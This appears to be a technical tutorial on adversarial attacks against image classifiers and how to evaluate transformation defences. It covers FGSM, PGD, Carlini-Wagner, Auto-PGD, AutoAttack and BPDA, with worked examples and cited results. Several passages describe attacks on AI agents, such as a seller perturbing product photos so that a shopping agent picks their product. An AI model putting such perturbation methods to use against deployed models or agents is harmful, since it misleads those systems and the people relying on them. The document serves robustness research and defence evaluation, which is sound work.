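Suppose the margin loss is a linear function of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02. The true class leads by 1.5, so the margin loss starts at −1.5. With a budget of 8/255, FGSM raises it by

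$$\frac{8}{255} \times 0.02 \times 3{,}072 \approx 1.93$$

The margin loss is now about 0.43 and the label has flipped. No other perturbation within the budget does better, because every value already contributes as much as it can. Moving each value by 8/255 in a random direction would typically shift the margin loss by only 0.035, about 2% of the shift required to flip the label. The smallest budget that works is 1.5/(0.02 × 3,072), or about 6.2/255.

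Colour values also have to stay between 0 and 1, so a black pixel cannot get darker. If a quarter of the values could not change for this reason, the shift would be 1.45 and the label would stay the same.

FGSM is exact for logistic regression, where the score is linear. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined deep networks that are linear only within small regions of the input space. An image and its FGSM version lay in different regions, and the line between them crossed more regions than a line in a random direction. The paper treats this as refuting the linear explanation of adversarial examples. That seems too strong, since a count of regions doesn't measure how much the slope changes between them. But the crossings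 do mean that the gradient at the original image may no longer be accurate by the end of a full-sized step.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tested FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. It roughly halved the accuracy of an Inception v3 classifier at a budget of 2/255, but accuracy barely fell further until the budget reached 32/255. Any attack that succeeds within 2/255 is also allowed within 32/255, because the larger budget includes every smaller change. FGSM misses these smaller changes because it always moves every value by the full budget.

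### Many small steps

Kurakin and colleagues' remedy was to repeat FGSM with a small step size α, starting from the original image:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\right)$$

The projection Π returns each value to within ε of its original and then to the range from 0 to 1. In "Adversarial examples in the physical world", each step moves each value by one colour level. The number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε counted in colour levels, so a budget of 8 gives ten steps. This basic iterative method beat FGSM at budgets below 48/255. The paper also tests a targeted version that aims for the class the network thinks least likely, which made the network misclassify most of the images it had labelled correctly, even at fairly small budgets.

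Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added a random starting point within the budget and used the method's name from optimisation, projected gradient descent (PGD). "Ascent" would be more accurate, since the attack increases the loss. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

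For an L2 budget, the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε. In the linear example, the weights have an L2 length of about 1.11. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can shift the margin by at most 0.55, so the label doesn't change. The attacker would need a perturbation of length 1.35 to change it.

Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways and attacked each version at 8/255:

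| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The second network does better on FGSM examples than on ordinary images, but PGD defeats it completely. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the narrow set of perturbations FGSM produces, which a network can learn to recognise. An FGSM result alone is therefore very weak evidence of robustness.

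### Searching for the smallest perturbation

The L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the sum of distance and penalty from the previous section, with the distance squared:

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + \delta)$$

where f is the remaining shortfall in logits, cut off at zero. The difficulty is choosing the penalty constant c.

The linear example shows how c affects the search. The shortest move that changes the label is along the weights, and a move of length s leaves a shortfall of 1.5 − 1.11s. Minimising s² + c(1.5 − 1.11s) gives s ≈ 0.55c. With c = 1 the search stops at a length of 0.55, short of the 1.35 required to reach the boundary. It first reaches the boundary when c is about 2.44. Binary search finds this value by trying a constant, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success. If c = 1 fails and c = 10 works, the next trials are 5.5 and 3.25, which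 work, and 2.125, which fails.

On a linear model, any constant above 2.44 gives the same result, because the penalty disappears at the boundary. The choice of constant matters more on real networks. In the original tests on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with constants below 0.1. It always succeeded with constants above 1, but produced larger changes.

The search must also keep every colour value between 0 and 1. Clipping values after each step can upset optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps. Clipping inside the objective causes a different problem, since a value that has gone past its limit has a gradient of zero and may never come back. The attack avoids both with a change of variables:

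$$x + \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$$

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the image is valid for every w, and the optimiser can search over w freely.

Gradient descent on the L-infinity norm reduces only the largest change to the input while another grows past it, and then oscillates between the two. The L-infinity version of the attack instead penalises every change above a threshold τ. When all the changes are below τ, it lowers τ by a tenth and repeats.

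The resulting perturbations can be so small that rounding the image to whole colour levels undoes them. The attack's inventors rounded each image, adjusted single pixels where necessary, and counted only the examples that still fooled the classifier.

All this makes the attack slow. The L2 version took roughly 10 to 100 times as long as most earlier methods. But it produces a distance for each image, and comparing those distances with any ε gives an upper bound on robust accuracy at that ε, whereas PGD has to be rerun for each one.

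### Setting up PGD

PGD needs a step size α and a number of steps N, which should be chosen together. Mądry and colleagues used α = 2.5ε/N with N = 100. This lets a colour value travel up to 2.5ε, more than the 2ε width of its allowed range. If αN is less than 2ε, some values may be unable to reach the far edge from a random start. If α is too large, the search keeps jumping over the places where the loss is highest.

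More steps usually strengthen an attack. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 50.0% after 7 steps and 45.8% after 20. Eventually the loss flattens out and further steps of the same size add nothing, so the step count alone is a poor guide to an attack's strength.

Random starts give the search several chances, and an image counts as broken if any of them works. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, both changes helped:

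| Steps | Starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The restarts gained more than the extra steps, but they multiplied the cost by 20 instead of 2.5.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images to see whether restarts might eventually find a much higher loss. The searches ended far apart, in nearly perpendicular directions, but with very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

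PGD found no adversarial examples for their own MNIST network even at an L2 budget of 4.5, where the perturbations are large enough to change which digit a person sees. An attack that used only the predicted labels showed that the network was much less robust. It had learned to threshold its input pixels, which probably hid the useful gradients. Agreement between restarts is evidence that the gradient search has settled, but there can still be points with higher loss that gradients don't lead to.

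Attacking each wrong class in turn improves the search further. An untargeted search tends to follow whichever wrong class looks closest at the start, which may not be the one it can reach. Croce and Hein compared five random starts of an untargeted attack with one targeted run at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. Across their CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, the targeted runs gave the lower accuracy in 35 of 36 cases. In one case, accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. The targeted attack had some advantage, with nine runs against five, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 12 points. On MNIST, the untargeted attack gave the lower accuracy on six of nine models.

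Checking the image after every step also helps. In one re-evaluation, Tramèr and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any step of PGD produced a misclassification, even if the final step did not.

### Ensemble Diversity, from 48% to 0%

Pang and colleagues proposed the Ensemble Diversity defence in 2019. It trains several networks together, with an extra term in the training loss that rewards differences in their predictions for the incorrect classes. This is meant to make a perturbation that fools one network less likely to fool the rest. They tested the defence with many attacks and reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 0.01.

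Tramèr and colleagues found nothing in the training method that should hide gradients, but the results looked odd. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained network, at 30.4% against 27.8%. The basic iterative method also tended to beat PGD, although the two attacks differ only in where they start. PGD had also run for only ten steps, each of size ε/10.

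Those settings may explain the second oddity. Ten steps of ε/10 can change a pixel value by at most ε. That is just enough to reach either edge of the budget from the original value, but if the random start shifts the value toward one edge, the search can't reach the other.

Tramèr and colleagues started from the inventors' own code and changed one thing at a time:

| Change, added to those above it | Accuracy |
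|---|---|
| Published settings | 48% |
| Step size three times larger | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel and Bethge's attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several runs of that attack | 0% |

Going beyond 250 steps made no difference. The size of each drop depends partly on the order in which the changes were made. With 250 steps, even the original step size would have let values move 25ε, so the larger step might have seemed less important if it had come later.

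PGD failed on the last 7% of images, so Tramèr and colleagues turned to Brendel and Bethge's attack. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, far outside the budget, and moves along the boundary between right and wrong labels towards the original. They generated the starting images using PGD with a budget of 0.15, fifteen times the real one. The original evaluation had included the basic iterative method, PGD and a version with momentum, but these are so similar that when one fails, the others probably will too.

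### Auto-PGD

The settings that worked on Ensemble Diversity won't suit every model. Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that the user chooses only the number of steps. It starts with large steps to explore the allowed region and reduces them when progress slows. Each run goes as follows:

1. From the current image $x_k$, take a gradient step of size η and project it back into the allowed set, which gives a candidate z. The step size η starts at 2ε. L-infinity attacks use the sign of the gradient, as before.
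2. Combine the candidate with the previous move, and project again:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\left(x_k + 0.75\,(z - x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1})\right)$$

3. Keep a record of the image with the highest loss so far.
4. At certain checkpoints, decide whether to halve η. Halve it if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if η stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.
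5. After halving, continue from the best image on record.

The last term in step 2 is momentum, which carries over a quarter of the previous move and steadies the search while the steps are large. With an L-infinity budget, a first step of 2ε sends every value with a nonzero gradient to one edge of its range, wherever it starts. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is 3% of the total steps shorter than the one before, with a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

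Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on the same 43 models they used to compare losses. These versions ran with and without momentum, each at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. Every attack used 100 steps and five restarts.

| Loss | Models where Auto-PGD beat all six | Average accuracy, PGD with momentum and step ε/4 | Average accuracy, Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
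| Margin | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The first column of results is a demanding test because it compares Auto-PGD with whichever version of PGD worked best on each model, which a real evaluator wouldn't know in advance. On average, though, the better schedule gains only one or two points, much less than switching from cross-entropy to DLR.

Auto-PGD did worse than fixed-step PGD mainly on models where a large step of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that these models have misleading gradients, and that PGD with such large steps behaves more like a partly guided random search.

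Auto-PGD would have immediately revealed the problem with the Ensemble Diversity defence. One version of the defence had a reported accuracy of 30.4% at a perturbation budget of 0.02, and a single untuned run with cross-entropy loss reduced that accuracy to 0.18%.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack, also by Croce and Hein, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

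- **Auto-PGD on cross-entropy**, untargeted, with one run of 100 steps.
- **Auto-PGD on targeted DLR**, with 100 steps for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- **FAB**, short for fast adaptive boundary, which looks for the smallest perturbation. It repeatedly treats the logits as linear, estimates the nearest point where the target class draws level with the true class, and moves towards it while staying close to the original image. It also tries nine target classes.
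- **Square Attack**, which uses no gradients. It changes the colours in a randomly placed square, keeps the change if the loss improves, and uses smaller squares as it goes on. It makes up to 5,000 queries.

If the model still classifies an image correctly after one attack, the image goes on to the next. The attacks differ because each can fail badly on some kind of model, as these results show. All figures are percentages of test images still classified correctly.

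| Model | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained on PGD examples | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| MNIST, trained on PGD examples | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
| CIFAR-10, Max-Mahalanobis centres | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

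The third model is the defence with fixed class centres from the previous section. Its logits are so widely spaced that attacks using the cross-entropy loss fail. The fourth keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its logits jump as the image changes. FAB found no adversarial examples for this model, and Square Attack, which doesn't need a smooth function, did best. The combined figure is lower still because the attacks succeed on different images.

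AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 non-random models, and the gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. Targeted Auto-PGD was the most dependable of AutoAttack's four attacks. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any model, while untargeted Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, but other attacks can still give less misleading estimates of robustness on particular models.

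### Cheaper and stronger suites

Running all four attacks takes a long time, and on many models most of that time is wasted. Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less Is More?*, a study from 2025, added the attacks one at a time and recorded the share of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that the model got wrong at 8/255:

| Attacks included | Success, adversarially trained network | Time | Success, network with obfuscated gradients | Time |
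|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 74 s | 64.3% | 22 s |
| + targeted Auto-PGD | 32.2% | 556 s | 75.6% | 193 s |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 1,258 s | 75.6% | 359 s |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 2,449 s | 86.5% | 672 s |

On the first network, FAB and Square Attack took more than three-quarters of the time and broke no further images. Results were almost the same on two other adversarially trained networks. On the network with obfuscated gradients, Square Attack added nearly 11 points. An evaluator who drops Square Attack to save time therefore needs some other reason to trust the gradients, whose reliability is in doubt when there is a transformation in front of the classifier.

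Melis and colleagues also compared results with and without random starts. On the three adversarially trained networks, the full suite's result changed by at most 0.1 points. Random starts helped in the MNIST and Ensemble Diversity tests because those tests attacked each image several times, and a single random start doesn't have that advantage.

Targeted Auto-PGD takes a lot of computation because it needs nine runs. In April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity presented an untargeted version that nearly matches it in one run, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*. Their simplest variant uses cross-entropy in the initial phase, where Auto-PGD computes its first gradient, and DLR after that. Using the two losses in the reverse order worked much less well.

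A second variant, A+, adds a few preliminary steps that maximise the negative of targeted DLR, with the tenth-ranked class as the target. These steps push the image away from a wrong class, but on a correctly classified image, the denominator of targeted DLR makes them also raise the third- and fourth-highest logits and lower the true class's. The search may therefore begin with more wrong classes whose logits are close to the true class's.

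On a CIFAR-10 network with 92.44% clean accuracy, the results at 8/255 were:

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 s |
| Auto-PGD, untargeted DLR | 68.23% | 276 s |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 s |
| Variant A+ | 67.44% | 275 s |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 s |

Variant A+ came within 0.2 points of targeted Auto-PGD on 11 of the 12 models tested, and within 0.7 on the other. It ran from a single start on eight of the models and took between an eighth and a fifth as long as Auto-PGD. On the other four, it ran from five starts and took more than half as long. All the models were robust networks, so, as with the probability margin, the result may not hold for an ordinary classifier.

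Xie and colleagues got a similar saving from their probability margin. For the first 25 steps, their attack either raises the strongest wrong class's probability or lowers the true class's, then it uses the full margin for the remaining 75. Within each stage, the step size falls smoothly from 2ε towards zero. The resulting accuracy was usually within a few tenths of a point of AutoAttack's, at 3% of its running time. Adding targeted Auto-PGD gave an accuracy 0.02 to 0.15 points lower than AutoAttack's on all 29 of their models, in a quarter of the time.

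They then ran 17 attacks in sequence on ten leading CIFAR-10 models. On nine of them, the accuracy was less than 0.2 points below AutoAttack's figure. On the tenth, which mixes the outputs of more than one classifier, it fell by 0.99 points, from 68.06% to 67.07%.

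## Testing a transformation with attacks made on the classifier alone

The simplest way to test a transformation defence is to attack the classifier alone, transform the resulting images, and count how many regain their correct labels. This oblivious test needs no new attack, and one batch of adversarial images can test any number of transformations. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) describe it as a common strategy and warn that it can make a vulnerable system look robust.

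### Counting the recovered labels

To test a transformation g in front of a classifier f:

1. Classify the clean test images and keep those that f labels correctly.
2. Attack f through its logits, for example with PGD on the margin loss, and keep the altered images x′ that f now mislabels.
3. Apply g to each x′.
4. Classify the results and count how many have the correct label again.

The recovery rate is the share of successful attacks that the transformation undoes:

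$$R = \frac{\#\{f(x) = y,\; f(x') \neq y,\; f(g(x')) = y\}}{\#\{f(x) = y,\; f(x') \neq y\}}$$

Kurakin and colleagues introduced this measure in 2016 under the name "destruction rate", because the transformation destroys the attack.

The recovery rate differs from robust accuracy. Suppose f labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly, an attack fools it on 750 of those, and the transformation restores the correct label for 450. The recovery rate is 450/750, or 60%. If the transformation also leaves 45 of the other 50 images correct, the system labels 495 of the 1,000 images correctly, so its accuracy under this attack is 49.5%. This ignores any of the 200 images f originally got wrong that the system happens to get right.

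### Controls

Transformations damage clean images too, so the test has to include clean images passed through g. Kurakin and colleagues' main transformation was to print an image, photograph it with a phone and crop the photograph. In one set of tests, they used only images that the classifier had labelled correctly before printing. For the basic iterative method at a budget of 4/255, photographing restored the correct label on 77.5% of the adversarial images. The classifier labelled only 92.2% of the photographed clean images correctly, so that was the realistic maximum for the adversarial images.

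*MissClick* (2026) attacks models that read a screenshot and choose where to click. On one model, JPEG compression cut the success rate of the paper's untargeted attack from 75.07% to below 21%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean screenshots from 84.20% to 79.25%.

A comparison between transformations is fair only if they do similar damage to clean images, since a harsher one will usually remove more of the perturbation. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) matched three simple transformations in this way for an AI agent that picks products from a web page. JPEG at quality 60 and a reduction to 3 bits each lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 points, and random noise lowered it by 2.5. Under the worst of eight attacks, the agent chose correctly on 40.0% of pages with JPEG, 36.7% with bit reduction and 30.0% with noise. With only 60 attacked pages, those differences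 are too small to rank the three.

The choice of attack needs the most care, because the attack that does best against the bare classifier can do worst after the transformation. Kurakin and colleagues' results at 16/255, with 102 randomly chosen images per row, show this reversal:

| Attack | Accuracy on adversarial images | Accuracy on photographs of them | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
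| Basic iterative method | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Iterative, aimed at the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

Their explanation is that iterative attacks rely on subtle adjustments, which a camera easily disturbs, whereas FGSM makes a cruder change. When they kept only adversarial images that the classifier mislabelled with at least 80% confidence, the recovery rate for the basic iterative method rose from 40.4% to 60.0%, so the attacks that worked best on the classifier alone were more fragile.

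They also tried simpler transformations on 1,000 images. Changing brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80 or 90% of the iterative attacks, but none undid every attack.

### How five transformations work

Guo and colleagues expected each of their five transformations to disrupt the perturbation in a different way.

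Cropping and rescaling cuts a square out of the image and enlarges it to the original size. Guo and colleagues took 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from each 224 by 224 image and averaged the classifier's predictions over them. Each crop covers about 16% of the image, and enlarging it stretches the perturbation by a factor of about 2.5 in each direction. An attack fits the perturbation to particular positions in the network's input, so moving and stretching the perturbation should weaken its effect.

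Bit-depth reduction rounds every colour value to one of a few levels. With 3 bits there are eight levels, about 36 steps apart on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A perturbation of 8 steps disappears unless it carries the value past a rounding point, which happens about 22% of the time if values are evenly spread. When it does, the change grows to 36 steps, so the average change is still 8. This suggests that rounding scrambles a perturbation more than it removes it.

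JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from flat to very fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, usually more coarsely for the finer ones. If the rounding step is 10, a strength of 41 becomes 40. A perturbation that raises the strength to 44 is removed, because 44 also rounds to 40, but one that raises it to 46 changes the result to 50. Guo and colleagues used JPEG quality 75 out of 100. Lin and colleagues tested whether rounding explains JPEG's effect by predicting how many pattern strengths would round back to their clean values. The prediction correlated only weakly with measured accuracy, at 0.19 for photographs containing text and 0.26 for the shop pages, so rounding seems to be only part of the explanation.

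Total variation minimisation discards half of the colour values at random and then looks for the smoothest image z that fits the rest:

$$\min_z \; \|M \odot (z - x)\|_2 + 0.03 \cdot \mathrm{TV}(z)$$

M is 1 for the values kept and 0 for the others, so the first term ignores the discarded values. The total variation, TV, adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and columns. Adversarial perturbations tend to be small local fluctuations, which raise the total variation, so the smoothest fit should leave them out. In Guo and colleagues' example, the perturbation almost vanished from the plain background, but the method also altered detailed parts of the picture.

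Image quilting rebuilds the picture from pieces of other pictures. Guo and colleagues collected a million patches of 5 by 5 pixels from clean ImageNet training images. For each part of the input, the method finds the most similar patches, picks one, and joins it to its neighbours along the least visible seam. The output contains no pixels from the altered image, but the attacker can still affect which patches the method picks, because the method compares them with that image.

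### Guo and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet

Guo and colleagues used four attacks: FGSM, a ten-step iterated FGSM, DeepFool, and the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack. DeepFool repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and moves the image towards the nearest decision boundary. They ran a light version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, with 100 optimisation steps and a fixed penalty constant instead of one found by binary search. They measured a perturbation's size as its L2 norm divided by the image's L2 norm. If an image's colour values have a root mean square of 0.5, a size of 0.06 means a typical change of 0.03 per value, or about 8/255.

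In the first experiment, the attacker had the weights of the classifier in use, an ordinary ResNet-50 with a clean accuracy of 76%. Without a transformation, FGSM succeeded 80 to 90% of the time and the other attacks nearly always succeeded. The classifier labelled 40 to 60% of the adversarial images correctly with cropping and rescaling, and 30 to 40% with total variation minimisation or quilting. With quilting, accuracy on adversarial images hardly fell as the attacks grew stronger, but quilting severely reduced accuracy on clean images.

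Cropping had an advantage here, because the network's training data included random crops but no images altered in the other four ways. Guo and colleagues therefore trained new networks on transformed images and tested them on the adversarial images made for the original network. All the transformations worked much better, and quilting defended against 80 to 90% of the images from each attack, even at a perturbation size of nearly 0.08.

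That experiment changed two things at once, because the classifier had learned to handle transformed images and the attacker no longer had its weights. In a further experiment, Guo and colleagues gave the attacker the retrained network but kept the transformation secret. The table gives percentage accuracies from both settings at a perturbation size of 0.06. The last row shows a rival defence from 2017 by Tramèr and colleagues, which trains a network on FGSM examples made against several models.

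| Defence | Attack computed on | No attack | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quilting | Original network | 70.07 | 65.45 | 65.59 | 65.20 | 64.11 |
| Quilting | Network in use | 69.66 | 39.55 | 33.22 | 34.54 | 30.51 |
| Total variation | Network in use | 66.29 | 31.37 | 40.99 | 44.69 | 48.41 |
| Cropping | Network in use | 65.41 | 49.52 | 43.89 | 44.92 | 41.06 |
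| Ensemble adversarial training | Network in use | 80.3 | 69.15 | 5.07 | 1.84 | 22.23 |

Quilting's accuracy under attack averages about 65% in the first row and 34% in the second. The defence is the same in both rows, so nearly half of the first-row accuracy depended on the attacker having the wrong weights. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression were weak once the attacker had the retrained network.

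Combining defences helped a little. The best system against attacks made on the original network averaged the predictions from cropping, total variation minimisation and quilting, and switched to a different architecture, Inception-v4. It kept about 71% accuracy under every attack, compared with 75.10% on clean images.

Guo and colleagues also conclude that their defences are 18 to 24 times more robust to DeepFool than ensemble adversarial training. However, the attacker in that comparison had full knowledge of the adversarially trained network but did not know about the transformations. They acknowledge that this favours their defences, but point out that adversarial training also has an advantage because it assumes some knowledge of the attacks.

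### The case for non-differentiable and random transformations

Guo and colleagues argued that a strong transformation should be hard to differentiate and should involve randomness. An attacker can compute gradients through a median filter, for example, and run any of the four attacks on the whole system. Total variation minimisation is harder to attack this way because its output is the solution of an optimisation problem, and quilting is harder still because it involves discrete choices between patches. Both can also produce a different output each time they run, so the attacker would need one perturbation that works for all the possible outputs. Guo and colleagues expected these properties to protect the system even if the attacker knew both the classifier and the transformation.

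The experiments by Guo and colleagues could not test whether a transformation's randomness or lack of a gradient hinders an attacker, because the attacker never tried to predict the transformation's output or differentiate it. Guo and colleagues took the results with the retrained networks as a sign that randomness is particularly important, since the three random transformations did best. But quilting had also done very well in the earlier experiments, where it always used the single nearest patch and so was not random. Cropping, which is easy to differentiate, had the highest average accuracy of the three when the attacker had access to the network in use.

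The argument also assumes that a defence gives more protection if it is harder to attack. Athalye and colleagues, who later defeated all five transformations, object that a defence is no more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

### Fragile perturbations and robust systems

A high recovery rate shows that the perturbations made for f are fragile under g. It does not show that every perturbation within the budget is. Suppose an image has only two pixels, which are equal when it is clean, and the margin loss is

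$$M = -1 + 9a - 3b$$

where a and b are the changes to the pixels and neither can exceed 0.2 in size. An attack on the classifier raises the first pixel by 0.2 and lowers the second by 0.2, which brings M to 1.4 and changes the label. Now let g replace both pixels with their average. The two changes cancel, M returns to −1, and the test records a recovery. But raising both pixels by 0.2 gives M = 0.2, which is also an error, and averaging leaves that change intact. An attack on the classifier alone passes over this perturbation because the other one gives a higher loss.

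The same thing happens with real defences. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, place a small learned filter, drawn at random from a set of four, in front of a fixed ImageNet classifier. Their first tests assume an attacker who has all the classifier's weights but does not know about the filters. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, one network with the filters kept an accuracy of 74.30%, compared with 84.66% on clean images. They also trained simpler versions of the filters to see which parts of the training mattered, and attacked each version with PGD:

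| Training of the filters | Accuracy, oblivious PGD | Accuracy, adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images and attacks on the bare classifier | 75.66% | 3.70% |
| The same, plus terms that make the filters' gradients differ | 76.19% | 53.78% |

The two versions differ by half a point on the oblivious test and by 50 points under the adaptive attack. The simpler filters were trained on the same kind of image that the oblivious test uses, so their high score is not surprising. Guesmi and Shafique describe their oblivious results as an upper bound on robustness.

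The fragility of adversarial examples has led some people to dismiss the threat. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) applied Kurakin and colleagues' measure to photographs taken from different distances and found that changing the distance severely disrupted most attacks. In the same month, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues agreed in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) that standard adversarial examples often fail in the physical world. But they optimised images and solid objects over a range of viewpoints and distortions, and these reliably fooled the classifier.

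Each image that still fools the classifier after the transformation is an adversarial example for the whole system. Kurakin and colleagues therefore treated the success rate of their photographed images as a lower bound on the rate an attacker could achieve by accounting for the camera.

### Correcting labels with a second attack

*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) bases a defence on the fragility of adversarial examples. Most attacks stop soon after an image crosses the boundary into a wrong class, so a small change should move it back. The method attacks the adversarial image again, lowering the score of its current label until the label changes, and takes the new label as the answer. It does not require the original image or its class.

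They tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with seven untargeted attacks. For each combination of dataset and attack, they chose 1,000 images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The recovery rate was always between 91% and 100%. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack moved images an average L2 distance of 0.157, and a second push of about 0.0005 was enough to undo it.

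The usual control with clean images works differently here because the method always changes the label, so it would turn every correctly labelled clean image into an error. It therefore needs a detector to first select which images to correct. With one such detector on ImageNet, the combined system correctly labelled 98.2% of adversarial images and 87.6% of clean ones.

All seven attacks targeted only the classifier, not the correction step. An attacker who knew about the correction step could push the image further past the boundary, or into a region where the nearest other class is also wrong. Morimoto and colleagues' tests with targeted attacks suggest that this might work well. When FGSM aimed for the class that the network had ranked fifth, the recovery rate fell to between 12% and 17%.

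They also tried a cruder method, which adds random noise to 25 copies of the image and takes a vote. At one noise level, this recovered 98.8% of the basic iterative examples on ImageNet and 97.3% of the DeepFool examples. A recovery rate above 95% on examples like these is therefore not hard to reach, which makes random noise a good baseline for any new transformation. The method did much worse against some other attacks.

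### When an attacker might not know about the transformation

Carlini and Wagner included an attacker of this kind in their study of detectors solely to show that some detectors failed even against it. Carlini and colleagues report that the pair later regretted not making this clear and discourage others from citing the study to justify assuming such an attacker.

Testing a defence with attacks made on the classifier alone can still be reasonable, because the right test depends on the defence's purpose and some attackers have little information. In a 2017 competition, for instance, attackers had no access to the models and did not know which defence they would face. Uesato and colleagues consider a trained image denoiser real progress in that setting, even though their attack, which had full access, cut its accuracy on ImageNet from 75% to 0%.

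Lin and colleagues describe a more practical case, in which a seller can alter a product's photograph to make a shopping agent choose that product. If the agent runs on an openly available model, the seller can compute the attack on that model without knowing how the agent's operator cleans its images. Testing the cleaning method with this attack assumes that the seller never learns what the method is. When Lin and colleagues instead optimised the attack through JPEG compression at quality 60, the agent's accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3%.

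The assumption is most plausible when the attacker gets no feedback, for example when they send one perturbed image to many systems at once. An attacker who can query the system will notice that an attack has failed and can try another. Athalye and colleagues think any convincing threat model should at least let the attacker query the system and know its architecture and training algorithm.

How common the transformation is also matters. Images on the web often go through JPEG compression, so a sensible attacker will prepare for it without knowing of any defence. Lin and colleagues tested this on questions about text in photographs, with a budget of 8/255. Compression at quality 20 kept accuracy at 66.9% against their first set of attacks, which included one prepared for JPEG qualities from 60 to 95. Accuracy fell to 57.1% when they added an attack prepared for qualities from 10 to 95, although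 the attacker still did not know which defence was in use.

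## Attacking through a transformation that has no useful gradient

An adaptive attack on a transformation defence follows the gradient of the whole system, f(g(x)), where g is the transformation and f is the classifier, instead of the gradient of f alone. If g is differentiable, standard software can compute this gradient automatically. If g rounds its input or picks patches from a database, its derivative is zero or missing, so the attacker has to approximate it. The usual method is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which uses the real transformation in the forward pass and a differentiable substitute in the backward pass.

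### Differentiating through the defence

Write L(u) for the loss when the classifier receives an image u. Behind a transformation, u = g(x), and the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) = J_g(x)^\top \, \nabla_u L(u)\big|_{u = g(x)}$$

The right-hand factor is the classifier's ordinary gradient at the transformed image. The left-hand factor uses the Jacobian of g, a table of how fast each output value changes with each input value.

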